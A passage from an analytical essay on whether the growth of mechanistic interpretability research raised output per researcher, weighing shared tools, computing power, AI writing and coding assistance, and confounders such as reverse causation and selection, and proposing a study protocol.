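| Code that groups no longer have to write | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Learning the library | −200 | −800 |
| Answering users' questions | −100 | −400 |
| Building | −900 | −900 |
| Upkeep | −600 | −600 |
| Net saving | −300 | 3,300 |
| Net saving per researcher, four to a group | −7.5 | 20.6 |

The library takes more time than it saves in a field of ten groups, but it saves time overall once there are at least thirteen. Growth can therefore raise output per researcher without anyone becoming more skilled.

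The gain of 20.6 hours is still small, about 0.6% of the 3,600 hours that someone working 1,800 hours a year works in two years. A library that people use every week could save much more. If it saved each researcher two hours a week for 45 weeks a year, that would be 5% of their time, before subtracting any time spent on the library itself. Several such tools together could noticeably raise output per researcher, but one tool used only occasionally would have to save an extraordinary amount of time to double it.

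Two assumptions probably make the saving in the table too large. The first is that every group would have written the code itself. A group that would otherwise have chosen another project saves no hours, although its new project may be more valuable. The second is that nobody else would have released a similar library. If a rival version had been due six months later, we should credit the first one only with the groups that adopted it in those six months. If ten of the forty groups did so, the net saving would again be −300 hours. This concern is realistic because the two versions of the circuit-tracing method appeared close together.

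A survey could replace most of the invented numbers. Users could say what they would have done without the tool and roughly how long it would have taken, and its makers could estimate their own hours. People tend to misjudge time they never spent, so it would help to ask a few groups that wrote their own code how long it took. For a release such as Gemma Scope, the calculation would also need to include the computing power DeepMind used.

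### Do easy tools narrow the research?

Researchers may choose questions because a tool can answer them, even when other questions matter more. Suppose 30 researchers out of 100 switch to questions that a new tool answers twice as fast, but each answer is worth half as much. The field produces 30% more results, but their total value doesn't change. Tasks would also seem to take less time, because people would measure the tasks that suit the tool.

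Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers from a recent survey and recorded the largest open model that each one studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Better open models were available. The team suggests that engineering obstacles were part of the reason. If so, a service such as NDIF would widen researchers' choices. But small models are also cheaper and often good enough for the question, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers would have preferred a larger one.

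Circuit-tracer's graphs often miss the features that explain why an attention head attends to a particular earlier word, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Induction heads, the field's best-known discovery, work by finding the right earlier word, so someone who relied only on these graphs would tend to study other mechanisms. Neuronpedia later partly addressed this by adding a tool that traces why attention features attend from one position to another.

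Releases can also keep people working on a method after its makers have become less enthusiastic about it. Google DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after it gave autoencoders lower priority. McDougall and colleagues attribute the release to a surge of work that used autoencoders to study models. The release may be sensible, since a tool can be useful after research on improving it slows down. So a rise in papers using Gemma Scope 2 would be weak evidence that the method was the best available.

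Timing researchers on a fixed set of tasks would partly guard against measuring only the work that tools have made easier. People who don't build the tools, such as safety teams, could choose the tasks before anyone measured the times, and include some that existing tools handle badly. If the hours spent on those tasks stayed the same while the hours spent drawing attribution graphs fell, the field would have become faster only at the questions its tools had made easy.

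## How much of the change came from computing power and AI assistance?

Google's trained autoencoders saved other people time because Google had already used a great deal of computing power to train them. A researcher with ten times the computing power may produce more in a year even if the field has not grown, and a count of results per person would not distinguish that gain from the benefit of having more colleagues. AI systems that write text and code cause the same problem, since both these systems and computing power became far more available as the field grew.

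### From laptops to data centres

Much of the early research needed little computing power. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with only one or two layers, and Redwood's team found the circuit for names in GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary laptop. The induction-head study was an exception because it required copies of 34 transformers saved throughout training.

Sparse autoencoders sharply increased the computing power used in interpretability research. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. This figure is safer than Nanda's spoken estimate that the two used about equal compute. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Including versions that use more or fewer features at a time, the team released over 2,000 autoencoders.

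Training one autoencoder with about 131,000 features took roughly 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, based on the paper's figures of 8 billion tokens, batches of 4,096 and 45 milliseconds per batch. If a typical autoencoder took as long, one eight-chip machine would have needed more than five years to train all 2,000, not counting trial runs or running Gemma 2 to produce the activations. Storage was also an obstacle, since the activations from a single location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes.

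Lieberum and colleagues contrast autoencoders with methods that need much less computing power, such as steering vectors, which push a model's activity in a chosen direction, and probes. A large computing budget therefore helps a laboratory a lot in some kinds of interpretability and hardly at all in others.

No published study seems to measure the gap between company laboratories and universities in this field, but indirect evidence suggests it is wide. Some of the most ambitious autoencoders, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, came from companies working on their own private models, so outsiders could not build on them directly. By contrast, *A peek inside the black box part 1* describes a small project that used GPT-2 small partly because it fits on consumer hardware. Released autoencoders and shared services such as NDIF narrow the gap for people who want to use large models, but they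 don't help people who want to train a new kind of autoencoder on a large model.

Access to AI assistance has become unequal too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A doctoral student's $40,000 stipend would run out in 17 days at the median rate.

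### Taking computing out of the exponent

To allow for computing power, we can add it to the scaling formula as a second input:

output = A × people^α × compute^β

Here compute is the total computing power used by the field, and A is a constant that covers everything else. If β is 0.2, doubling compute raises output by about 15% when the number of people stays the same.

The following field is invented.

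| | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30 | 120 | 4-fold |
| Total computing power | 1 unit | 16 units | 16-fold |
| Results a year | 20 | 139 | 7-fold |
| Results per researcher | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.74-fold |

Someone who ignored computing would calculate an exponent of 1.4, because 4^1.4 is about 7, and would conclude that the field had strongly increasing returns. With β at 0.2, the correction goes like this:

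1. The 16-fold rise in computing multiplies output by 16^0.2, which is 1.74.
2. Dividing the 7-fold growth in output by 1.74 leaves 4-fold growth.
3. The number of researchers also grew 4-fold, so α is 1.

An α of 1 means that doubling the number of researchers, with no extra computing power, would double output. The field's growth could still have raised output per researcher. If newcomers bring as much computing power with them as existing researchers have, doubling the field doubles both inputs and multiplies output by 2^1.2, or 2.3. The exponent, 1.2, is α + β. A foundation that funds twenty researchers usually pays for their computing too, so 1.2 is the more useful figure for its decision. On this reading, the 1.74-fold gain per researcher is the product of two equal factors of 1.32, one from each person having four times the computing power and one from the field being larger.

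Nobody appears to have estimated β for mechanistic interpretability. OpenAI's survey gives a crude hint for research at a company that trains large models. The survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the two losses would reduce output equally, the formula implies that β is about 1.4 times α, so computing power matters more than headcount. That ratio is surely too high for someone studying a small model on a laptop.

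The count of labelled conference papers can show what different values of β would imply. Under steady staff growth, papers per full-time equivalent rose 1.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, which also gives an exponent of about 1.4. If α is 1, computing power would explain the whole rise under these conditions:

| Assumed β | Growth in total computing needed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 360-fold |
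| 0.2 | about 19-fold |
| 0.3 | about 7-fold |

A 19-fold rise is believable for the largest projects. Anthropic's autoencoder of October 2023 found about 4,000 features in a one-layer model, and ten months later Gemma Scope had 30 million. Such a rise is much less believable for the typical author of a conference paper, who may have used the same university machines in both years.

The field's total compute is a poor input to the formula when one laboratory uses most of it. Suppose ten of a field's hundred researchers work at one laboratory, everyone is equally productive at first, and only that laboratory's computing power grows, tenfold. With β at 0.2, the laboratory's output rises by 58%, so the field's output rises by about 6%. But if the laboratory already used nearly all the field's computing power, the field's total would also rise almost tenfold, and the formula would give a gain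 of nearly 58% for the whole field. Estimating the effect separately for groups with large and small computing budgets would avoid this error.

The result also depends on how computing power is counted. Gemma Scope used its computing power in 2024, but people were still benefiting from it in 2025, so part of that computing should be counted in later years. The economists' measure of "effective researchers" already includes spending on computers, so anyone who uses it for the number of people should leave out the separate compute term to avoid counting computing twice.

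### AI-written papers at the field's workshop

Authors rarely record how much AI helped them, so researchers have to infer it from the text. The organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop did this by running a commercial AI-text detector on every submission to the July 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 workshops.

Between the first and last of these editions, single-author submissions grew roughly fifteenfold, from about 13 to nearly 200, while submissions with several authors grew less than fivefold. The single-author share of submissions rose from about 9% to 24%. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Single-author papers and papers from repeat first authors also contained more AI-written text than average. Single-author papers also increased at the journal TMLR, by 13-fold in a year.

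These changes would distort fractional counting. A researcher who wrote a paper with three colleagues received a quarter of the credit. If she now writes one alone with an AI system doing part of the work, she receives all of it, even though the system may have contributed as much as the colleagues did.

The organisers used the detector's scores to calculate the share of each paper's passages that looked AI-written, and papers with a high share were much less likely to be accepted. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organisers chose as the best, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. In 2026 the organisers also rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, after one of them had checked each for an incomprehensible abstract or invented references. Counting accepted or spotlight papers therefore inflates output much less than counting submissions would.

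But reviewers also use AI, which makes acceptance a weaker filter. In 2026 the detector flagged every passage in 17% of the reviews as AI-written. Among reviews of 24 heavily AI-written papers, those that looked fully AI-written gave scores 1.38 points higher on average than those that looked fully human. If more reviewers rely on AI, more weak papers will be accepted.

The detector measures only writing style. A paper could score near zero even if an AI system designed and ran every experiment, as long as the researcher wrote the text herself. A paper based on a year of careful experiments might score high because its author had a chatbot polish her English. The link between AI-written text and rejection also doesn't show that using AI makes research worse, since people with weak results may rely on it more, and reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot.

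Detectors also have to keep up with the models. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that the word "delve", a well-known sign of chatbot prose, was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. A detector that relied on such words would show AI use falling. The workshop organisers used one recent version of their program for all three editions, so the standard is at least constant. Pangram, which makes the program, claims that this generation is better at recognising text from newer models and text altered to sound human, and makes fewer mistakes with non-native English. These are the company's claims about its own product, but they also indicate where earlier versions were weaker.

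### Do scientists who use AI write more papers?

The best large study of AI writing help covers most of this period but leaves out mechanistic interpretability. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted authors as AI adopters from their first abstract with a chatbot's word patterns, then compared how many papers adopters and similar non-adopters posted before and after. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, a biology server, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The arXiv gain was smaller, about 24%, for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, who presumably needed less help with the language.

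The arXiv figure is the closest to mechanistic interpretability, even though the team excluded the core AI subfields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the result. If it holds here, and every interpretability author used such tools in 2025 but none did in 2023, the tools would have raised papers per person 1.36-fold. That is about half of the 1.8-fold rise on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a 1.3-fold rise to explain. If only half of the authors used AI, the effect would be 1.18-fold. The true contribution was probably smaller still, since some people were already using chatbots to write in 2023.

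Even the 36% may be too high. Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause. A researcher who has a busy year submits more papers, so one of them is more likely to look AI-written. The study would then date her adoption of AI to that busy period even if AI had contributed nothing. Evidence also suggests that productive researchers were the most likely to use AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analyzes 1.1 million papers published up to September 2024 and estimates more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors often post preprints, and in papers on crowded topics. It finds that AI-modified text grew fastest in computer science.

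Kusumegi and colleagues also examined reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, one of the conferences in the count of labelled papers. Papers with more complex prose tended to get higher scores if they were written without AI, but lower scores if they were AI-assisted. They take this as a sign that polished language can hide a weak contribution, so some of the additional papers probably contain less than earlier papers did.

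*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) found a much larger effect, but mostly for tools other than chatbots. It covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, going back to 1980 and excluding computer science. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. "Using AI" mostly means applying machine learning to a scientific problem, for example training a network to classify images of cells, and the most common methods are much older than chatbots. Every mechanistic interpretability researcher already works with machine learning, so the threefold difference doesn't show how chatbots affected their output.

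Hao and colleagues' findings about whole fields may apply better here. AI-based papers covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and later researchers engaged with one another 22% less. A tool can therefore benefit individual scientists while the field gains less than their combined publications suggest.

Bekkerman and colleagues looked at total output in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Most trends in scientific writing continued past 2022 without a break, but growth in computer science papers appears to have sped up, which they associate with language models. Because the totals include newcomers' papers, they can't show whether each researcher was writing more.

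### Coding speed

Interpretability researchers spend much of their time programming, so faster programming might matter more to them than faster writing. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI-assisted programming in the first half of 2025. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks on software they had maintained for years, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, but believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

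METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think the true saving was probably larger, because many developers now refused to do any tasks without AI, and those who gained most from it were probably among them. METR also had trouble timing developers who had several AI agents working at once.

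People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were that large. Its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

A gain in coding speed also shrinks on its way to finished research, because researchers have to choose questions, read and interpret results too. A formula from METR (2026) shows by how much:

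overall gain = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of time a researcher spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding became, and σ measures how well extra code can substitute for the other work. At σ = 0, extra code can't replace any of that work, and each experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking. The table uses a hypothetical researcher who spent 40% of her time coding.

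| | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.9 |
| σ = 2 | 1.40 | 4.6 |

When coding is twice as fast, σ makes little difference, and the researcher produces 25–40% more. When coding is ten times as fast, the gain depends almost entirely on σ. She produces about 60% more if someone still has to interpret each result, and far more if she can replace careful reasoning with hundreds of quick experiments.

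Data from software companies suggest that the smaller gains, in the rows where σ is low, are more realistic. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI tools and found that coding became more productive, but only part of the gain led to more software. With AI agents, code took longer to check and more of it needed revising. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers. Those who used agents wrote 741% more lines of code but released only 20% more software. In interpretability, checking whether a circuit really explains a behaviour could slow researchers in the same way.

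### Which years could AI have affected?

AI assistance can explain very little of the change before 2023, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The early work on circuits, induction heads, superposition and the circuit for predicting names was public by then. AI writing help could have affected papers from 2023 onwards.

Useful coding agents came too late to affect most of the evidence on output in 2025. The 100 papers labelled mechanistic interpretability in Khanbayov and Kurban's 2025 count came from five conferences with submission deadlines between October 2024 and May 2025, before METR's second trial began. METR's first trial, which matches those months best, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Interpretability researchers may have done better, since they often write short new programs instead of changing large, familiar ones, but coding help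 is very unlikely to have doubled their output.

The situation appears different in measurements from 2026. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up is the difference between two models released in the same year. It comes from one pilot on one task, and it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

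METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The evidence is hard to check from outside because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out, at Anthropic's request, most of what its researchers found most informative.

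Adjusting 2025 output with a 2026 estimate of AI's help can reverse the conclusion. Dividing the 1.8-fold rise in papers per full-time equivalent by 2, the gain that METR's survey participants reported for March 2026, would make output per person appear to have fallen by 10%. Dividing by 1.3, their estimate for March 2025, leaves a rise of about 1.4-fold, and even that correction is probably too large because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The workshop's 24% share of solo papers is also a 2026 figure, from July, so the increase since 2024 includes seven months in which agents were improving quickly.

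The main exception is work that appeared outside the conferences in the second half of 2025. A laboratory can publish an essay on its website the week it finishes it, and the workshop's December 2025 edition took submissions after the main conferences had closed theirs. A study that includes web essays and workshop papers should therefore record the month each one appeared, so that readers can check whether the results change without the last six months of 2025.

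## Can the effect of the field's growth be separated from everything else?

If output per researcher rose as the field grew, the growth might not have caused the rise, even if the measure of output allowed perfectly for computing power, AI assistance and changed publishing habits. A breakthrough can raise output and attract recruits at the same time, early researchers may differ from later ones, and people may solve the easiest problems first.

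### Breakthroughs, recruits and easy problems

Higher output per person can cause a field to grow, rather than the other way round, which economists call reverse causation. Suppose a field of 20 people produces 20 results a year. Someone finds a better method, with which each person can produce 1.5. News of it attracts 60 newcomers, and the 80 people now produce 120 results. Output has grown 6-fold and headcount 4-fold, so the scaling exponent is 1.29, which looks like increasing returns. But the newcomers made no one more productive, and output per person would have reached 1.5 if nobody had joined. A funder who trusted the exponent and paid for another 80 people would expect about 294 results a year and get 240.

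Something like this may have happened in quantum computing when its exponent jumped in the mid-1990s. Bettencourt and colleagues write that the discoveries of those years also opened the field to people with other kinds of expertise and changed how it recruited. The higher exponent therefore reflects both the value of the discoveries and any benefit of having more colleagues. Sparse autoencoders may likewise have both raised output directly and drawn new people into interpretability after 2023.

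Knowing whether the researchers or the results came first would help, but yearly data are too coarse to show it. Khanbayov and Kurban found that many AI topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences within one to three years. People may also join because they expect a breakthrough, and so arrive before the results that attracted them.

The second problem is selection. If the most capable or committed people join a field early, average output falls as the field grows, even if newcomers help everyone. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force in research tripled. They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of college education. Their estimate depends on a model in which pay reflects ability,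 and it draws partly on the lower earnings of people who left research compared with those who stayed. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, whom they cite, have more direct evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the country expanded doctoral places in 2002.

The few hundred people working in mechanistic interpretability are a tiny share of those who train in machine learning, so the field could grow tenfold without lowering its standards. If applications grew faster than places, later recruits may even have been stronger than early ones.

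Whether to correct for selection depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether colleagues help one another should correct for it. A foundation about to pay for twenty more researchers should not, because it will get the recruits who are available, and they may differ from the researchers already in the field.

Depletion, the using up of easy problems, is the third problem. In the model that Ekerdt and Wu use,

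new ideas per unit of research ability = (existing ideas)^φ

If φ is −0.2, a tenfold larger stock of ideas cuts each researcher's output by 37%. If φ is 0.2, because old ideas help people find new ones, output rises by 58%. Even a field of constant size would use up its easy problems, although more slowly, so newcomers are not necessarily the cause of a fall in output per person. Selection, meaning a fall in researchers' average ability as the field grows, is also easy to mistake for ideas getting harder to find. When Ekerdt and Wu allowed for falling ability, their forecast of long-run economic growth became 1.85 times as high, because they attributed less of the decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find.

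A breakthrough raises the measured exponent, while depletion and weaker recruits lower it. An exponent of 1 could therefore result from large effects that cancel out.

### What six yearly figures can show

There are six yearly figures from 2020 to 2025. Suppose they are excellent, with an exact headcount that grew tenfold at a steady rate. The precision of the exponent can then be calculated in five steps.

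1. Take logarithms of both series. The formula then becomes log output = constant + α × log headcount, so α is the slope of a straight line through six points. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so neighbouring years lie 0.46 apart on the headcount axis.
2. Decide how far output strays from the line. An error of 0.2 in the logarithm means that a typical year's output is about 20% too high or too low. Chance alone could cause this in a field that publishes about 25 papers a year, because such a count typically varies by about 5.
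3. Measure how widely the headcounts are spread. The six points lie 0.23, 0.69 and 1.15 on either side of the middle. Their squares add up to 3.71, whose square root is 1.93.
4. Divide the error by the spread. 0.2 ÷ 1.93 gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the exponent.
5. Turn this into a 95% interval. With plenty of data, one would go about 2 standard errors each way. Six points, minus the two quantities fitted (the slope and the constant), leave only four to judge the error by, which raises the multiplier to 2.78. The interval is therefore about ±0.29.

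An estimate of 1.2 would come with a range from 0.91 to 1.49, so it could not be distinguished from 1, the value at which output per person stays the same as the field grows. Each time the field doubles, output per person would fall 6% at the bottom of that range and rise 40% at the top.

Headcount would have to grow 28-fold instead of tenfold for an estimate of 1.2 to lie just outside the margin. Real exponents may also be much closer to 1. Dong and colleagues found an exponent of 1.074 for mathematics, with an error of only 0.006 because they had hundreds of subfields to compare. To detect 1.074 from six yearly points, a field would have to grow nearly 8,000-fold, for example from 10 people to almost 80,000.

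Using quarters instead of years barely helps. It gives 24 points, but each covers a fourth as much work and is about twice as noisy, so the standard error stays near 0.10. Having more points narrows the interval only to about ±0.21, and even that assumes the noise in one quarter is independent of the noise in the next.

Adding computing power as a second input makes the interval much wider. If the logarithms of computing power and headcount had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would more than triple and the interval would widen to about ±1.06. An estimate of 1.2 would then be compatible with anything from 0.1 to 2.3. Six data points are therefore too few to correct for computing power, and uncertainty about the headcount would add to the error.

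More evidence has to come from comparisons between subjects or between people.

### Comparing similar subjects over the same years

One could count papers and authors in several machine learning subjects and check whether output per person rose more in those that grew faster. Suppose interpretability's headcount quadrupled and its output per person rose 1.8-fold, while in similar subjects headcount doubled and output per person rose 1.5-fold. Interpretability's figures alone imply that total output grows as headcount to the power 1.42. Relative to the other subjects, its headcount grew 2-fold and its output per person 1.2-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.26. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the subjects equally, such as chatbots that help with writing.

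This assumes that interpretability would have followed the same path as the others if it had grown at their pace. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) shows one way to make such an assumption believable. It examines what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. For each paper the scientist had led in the last five years of life, software collected the articles most similar in wording and keywords, ignoring who had written or cited them. Each set of articles was one subfield.

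The team then looked for matching papers by leading scientists who were still alive. Matches had to come from the same journal and year, with a similar scientist's age, number of authors and citation count. A 1998 paper in *Science* by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had ten matches. The team compared 3,076 subfields that had lost one of 452 scientists with 31,142 that had not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which is the main evidence that they were comparable.

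After the scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields than their counterparts elsewhere. Researchers who had never worked with the dead scientists published 8.6% more. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, but the margin of error included no change. That estimate drew on more than 3,000 affected subfields, so a study of one subject is unlikely to settle the effect on total output.

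With a single subject to study, a rough check is to repeat the analysis on each comparison subject as if it were interpretability. If interpretability had the largest unexplained gain of 21 subjects, that would happen by chance alone about 1 time in 21.

The choice of comparison subjects could easily decide the result. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, while reinforcement learning grew smoothly. How impressive interpretability looks might depend on which of the two it is compared with. Subjects also share researchers. According to Bettencourt and colleagues, about 15% of the authors who wrote on cosmic strings or cosmological inflation wrote on both. If interpretability drew its recruits from a comparison subject, its growth could have lowered output there, and the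 gap between the two would exaggerate the benefit of growth.

### Following the same researchers

One could reduce the effect of selection by following the people who were already in the field, such as everyone who published on interpretability in 2021 or 2022, and recording what each produced in later years. The group would exclude newcomers, so weaker ones could not pull down the average. This approach assumes that these people's careers would have followed a predictable path if the field had not grown.

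Careers change, however, and several early researchers now lead teams, which may put their names on more papers while leaving them less time for experiments. The quality of their work may also decline with age. The economics paper *Publish or perish* (unrelated to the LessWrong post of that name) covers 5.6 million biomedical articles and finds that the quality of a scientist's work declines steadily over a career. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer. Someone who followed only the interpretability researchers still active in 2025 would likewise mistake the departure of weaker colleagues for an improvement in everyone else.

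A more basic difficulty is that everyone in the field faces the same headcount in a given year. If everyone produced more in 2025 than in 2022, the cause could be their new colleagues or anything else that changed between those years. Separating the effect of growth therefore requires comparing parts of the field that grew at different speeds. Suppose people who worked on autoencoders in 2022 doubled their output by 2025, while people in a slower-growing area produced 50% more. The remaining 1.33-fold difference could be due to growth, but it could also be due to autoencoders being the better idea, which brings back the problem of reverse causation.

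### Events from outside the field

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of growth is to find people who joined or left a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects. In mathematics, the collapse of the Soviet Union brought in such people. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects from Americans. In integral equations they published 1.4 papers for every American one, but in statistics only 0.06. More than 1,000 of them emigrated after 1992, many to the United States. Some American subjects were suddenly crowded while others hardly changed, and nobody had chosen a speciality with the collapse in mind.

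Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output rose much. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same institutions, but students of Americans with Soviet-style research programmes lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

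In 1990, as Soviet visitors were beginning to arrive in large numbers, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis called the contact with them "fantastic". But new colleagues may bring excellent ideas and still take jobs and journal space, so asking interpretability researchers whether newcomers helped them would miss part of the effect. Borjas and Doran's result for mathematicians may not apply to interpretability, because they explain it by limits on jobs and attention, and the number of interpretability jobs grew after 2020.

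A funder's budget can also provide an outside event. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million in exchange for changing direction by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides.

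Money therefore attracts mostly people who are already close to the subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports, from the same research, that being in the top 1% for similarity to a grant topic raised the chance of applying by about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A grant for mechanistic interpretability would probably attract people who already study language models in other ways, some of whom would only relabel their work. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also suggests that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

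One could estimate the effect of interpretability's growth using the number of places on training programmes such as MATS, in years when office space or a donor's budget, rather than the quality of applicants, determined that number. This assumes that extra places affect output only by adding people, which is doubtful because programmes also provide computing power and use up mentors' time.

Such events are probably too small as well. If extra places raised the headcount by 10%, an exponent of 1.2 would mean about 12% more output. With an error of 0.2 in each year's figure, comparing the years before and after would give an estimate of the exponent with a standard error of about 3. A larger event came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its foundation's grants for AI safety stopped. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so the two effects would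 be hard to separate.

### Newcomers and incumbents

The last design compares the output of newcomers with that of people already in the field. It uses data on who wrote each study and the year each person first worked in the field.

It is better to compare groups of researchers at the same stage, such as the second year of those who joined in 2021 with the second year of those who joined in 2023. Comparing this year's newcomers with this year's incumbents is unfair to the newcomers, because less productive incumbents may have already left. Suppose ten people join in 2021, five of whom produce two results a year and five one. The less productive five leave after two years. Ten people with the same mix of output join in 2023. They average 1.5 results a year and the remaining incumbents average 2, so the newcomers look 25% less productive, although the two groups were identical when they joined.

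Newcomers' work can also be better than average. In the study of scientists' deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. The outsiders worked on mainstream questions but drew on different earlier research. A physicist or neuroscientist who joins interpretability might have a similar influence, but a count of papers would not measure that influence.

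Recruits' backgrounds also affect their output. Gautheron (2023) followed a cohort of high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning a new area shaped how they moved between topics. Someone from language research will probably be productive sooner than someone from biology, so a change in where recruits come from could be mistaken for a change in their value.

Shared credit is the main obstacle to isolating the effect of the field's growth. When a trainee writes her first paper with a mentor such as Neel Nanda, nobody outside the project can tell how much of it he would have produced alone. Fractional counting credits each of them with half the paper, which may be too much or too little. If mentors' solo work fell while joint papers increased, a study that counted only the newcomers' papers would overstate what they added.

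### A protocol

No single design is convincing, but a group could combine them in one study and publish its rules before counting anything.

1. **Corpus.** Collect every mechanistic interpretability study first made public from 2020 to 2025, including web essays, with one record per study and the corrections for publication shift. Sort the studies into about a dozen subtopics, such as autoencoders, circuits and causal abstractions. Do the same for at least eight comparison subjects in machine learning, chosen before anyone looks at their output.
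2. **Headcount.** Count everyone who worked on a study or maintained a released tool during the year, in full-time equivalents. Ask a sample of them how they divided their time between subtopics. Repeat the analysis with a plain count of different people, to see whether the answer depends on the estimates of working time.
3. **Quality-weighted output.** Give a study one point if its main claim holds up and another if an outside team depends on it within twelve months. A two-year window would leave the 2025 studies unscored until the end of 2027. Check a random sample from each year where there are too many studies to check them all, and report the results without the point for reuse as well, since a larger field has more potential users.
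4. **Controls.** Estimate the exponent from

   log output = level of the subject + effect of the year + α × log headcount + β × log computing power + error

A comparison of subtopics across years can include a separate level for each subtopic, to allow for those that always produce more per person, and an effect for each year, to remove changes that all subtopics share, such as better AI assistance. Using the headcount from the start of each year prevents a sudden breakthrough from raising output and headcount in the same observation. Another check is to follow the people who were active in 2022 and see whether their output rose most in the subtopics that gained the most newcomers.

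Controlling for the year would also remove any gain that all the interpretability subtopics share. If TransformerLens helped every subtopic equally, comparing the subtopics would show no benefit. The study therefore includes comparison subjects from outside interpretability. A gain that the subtopics share and the outside subjects lack could come from the field's tools, but it could just as well come from fashion or funding.

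With 20 subjects, an error of 0.2 in each year's output and realistic differences in growth, the interval around α would be about ±0.14, narrow enough to tell an α of 1.2 from 1. But the output of a subtopic with six studies a year varies by about 40% through chance alone. That much noise would widen the interval to ±0.27, and the group would then need about 36 subjects to tell 1.2 from 1.

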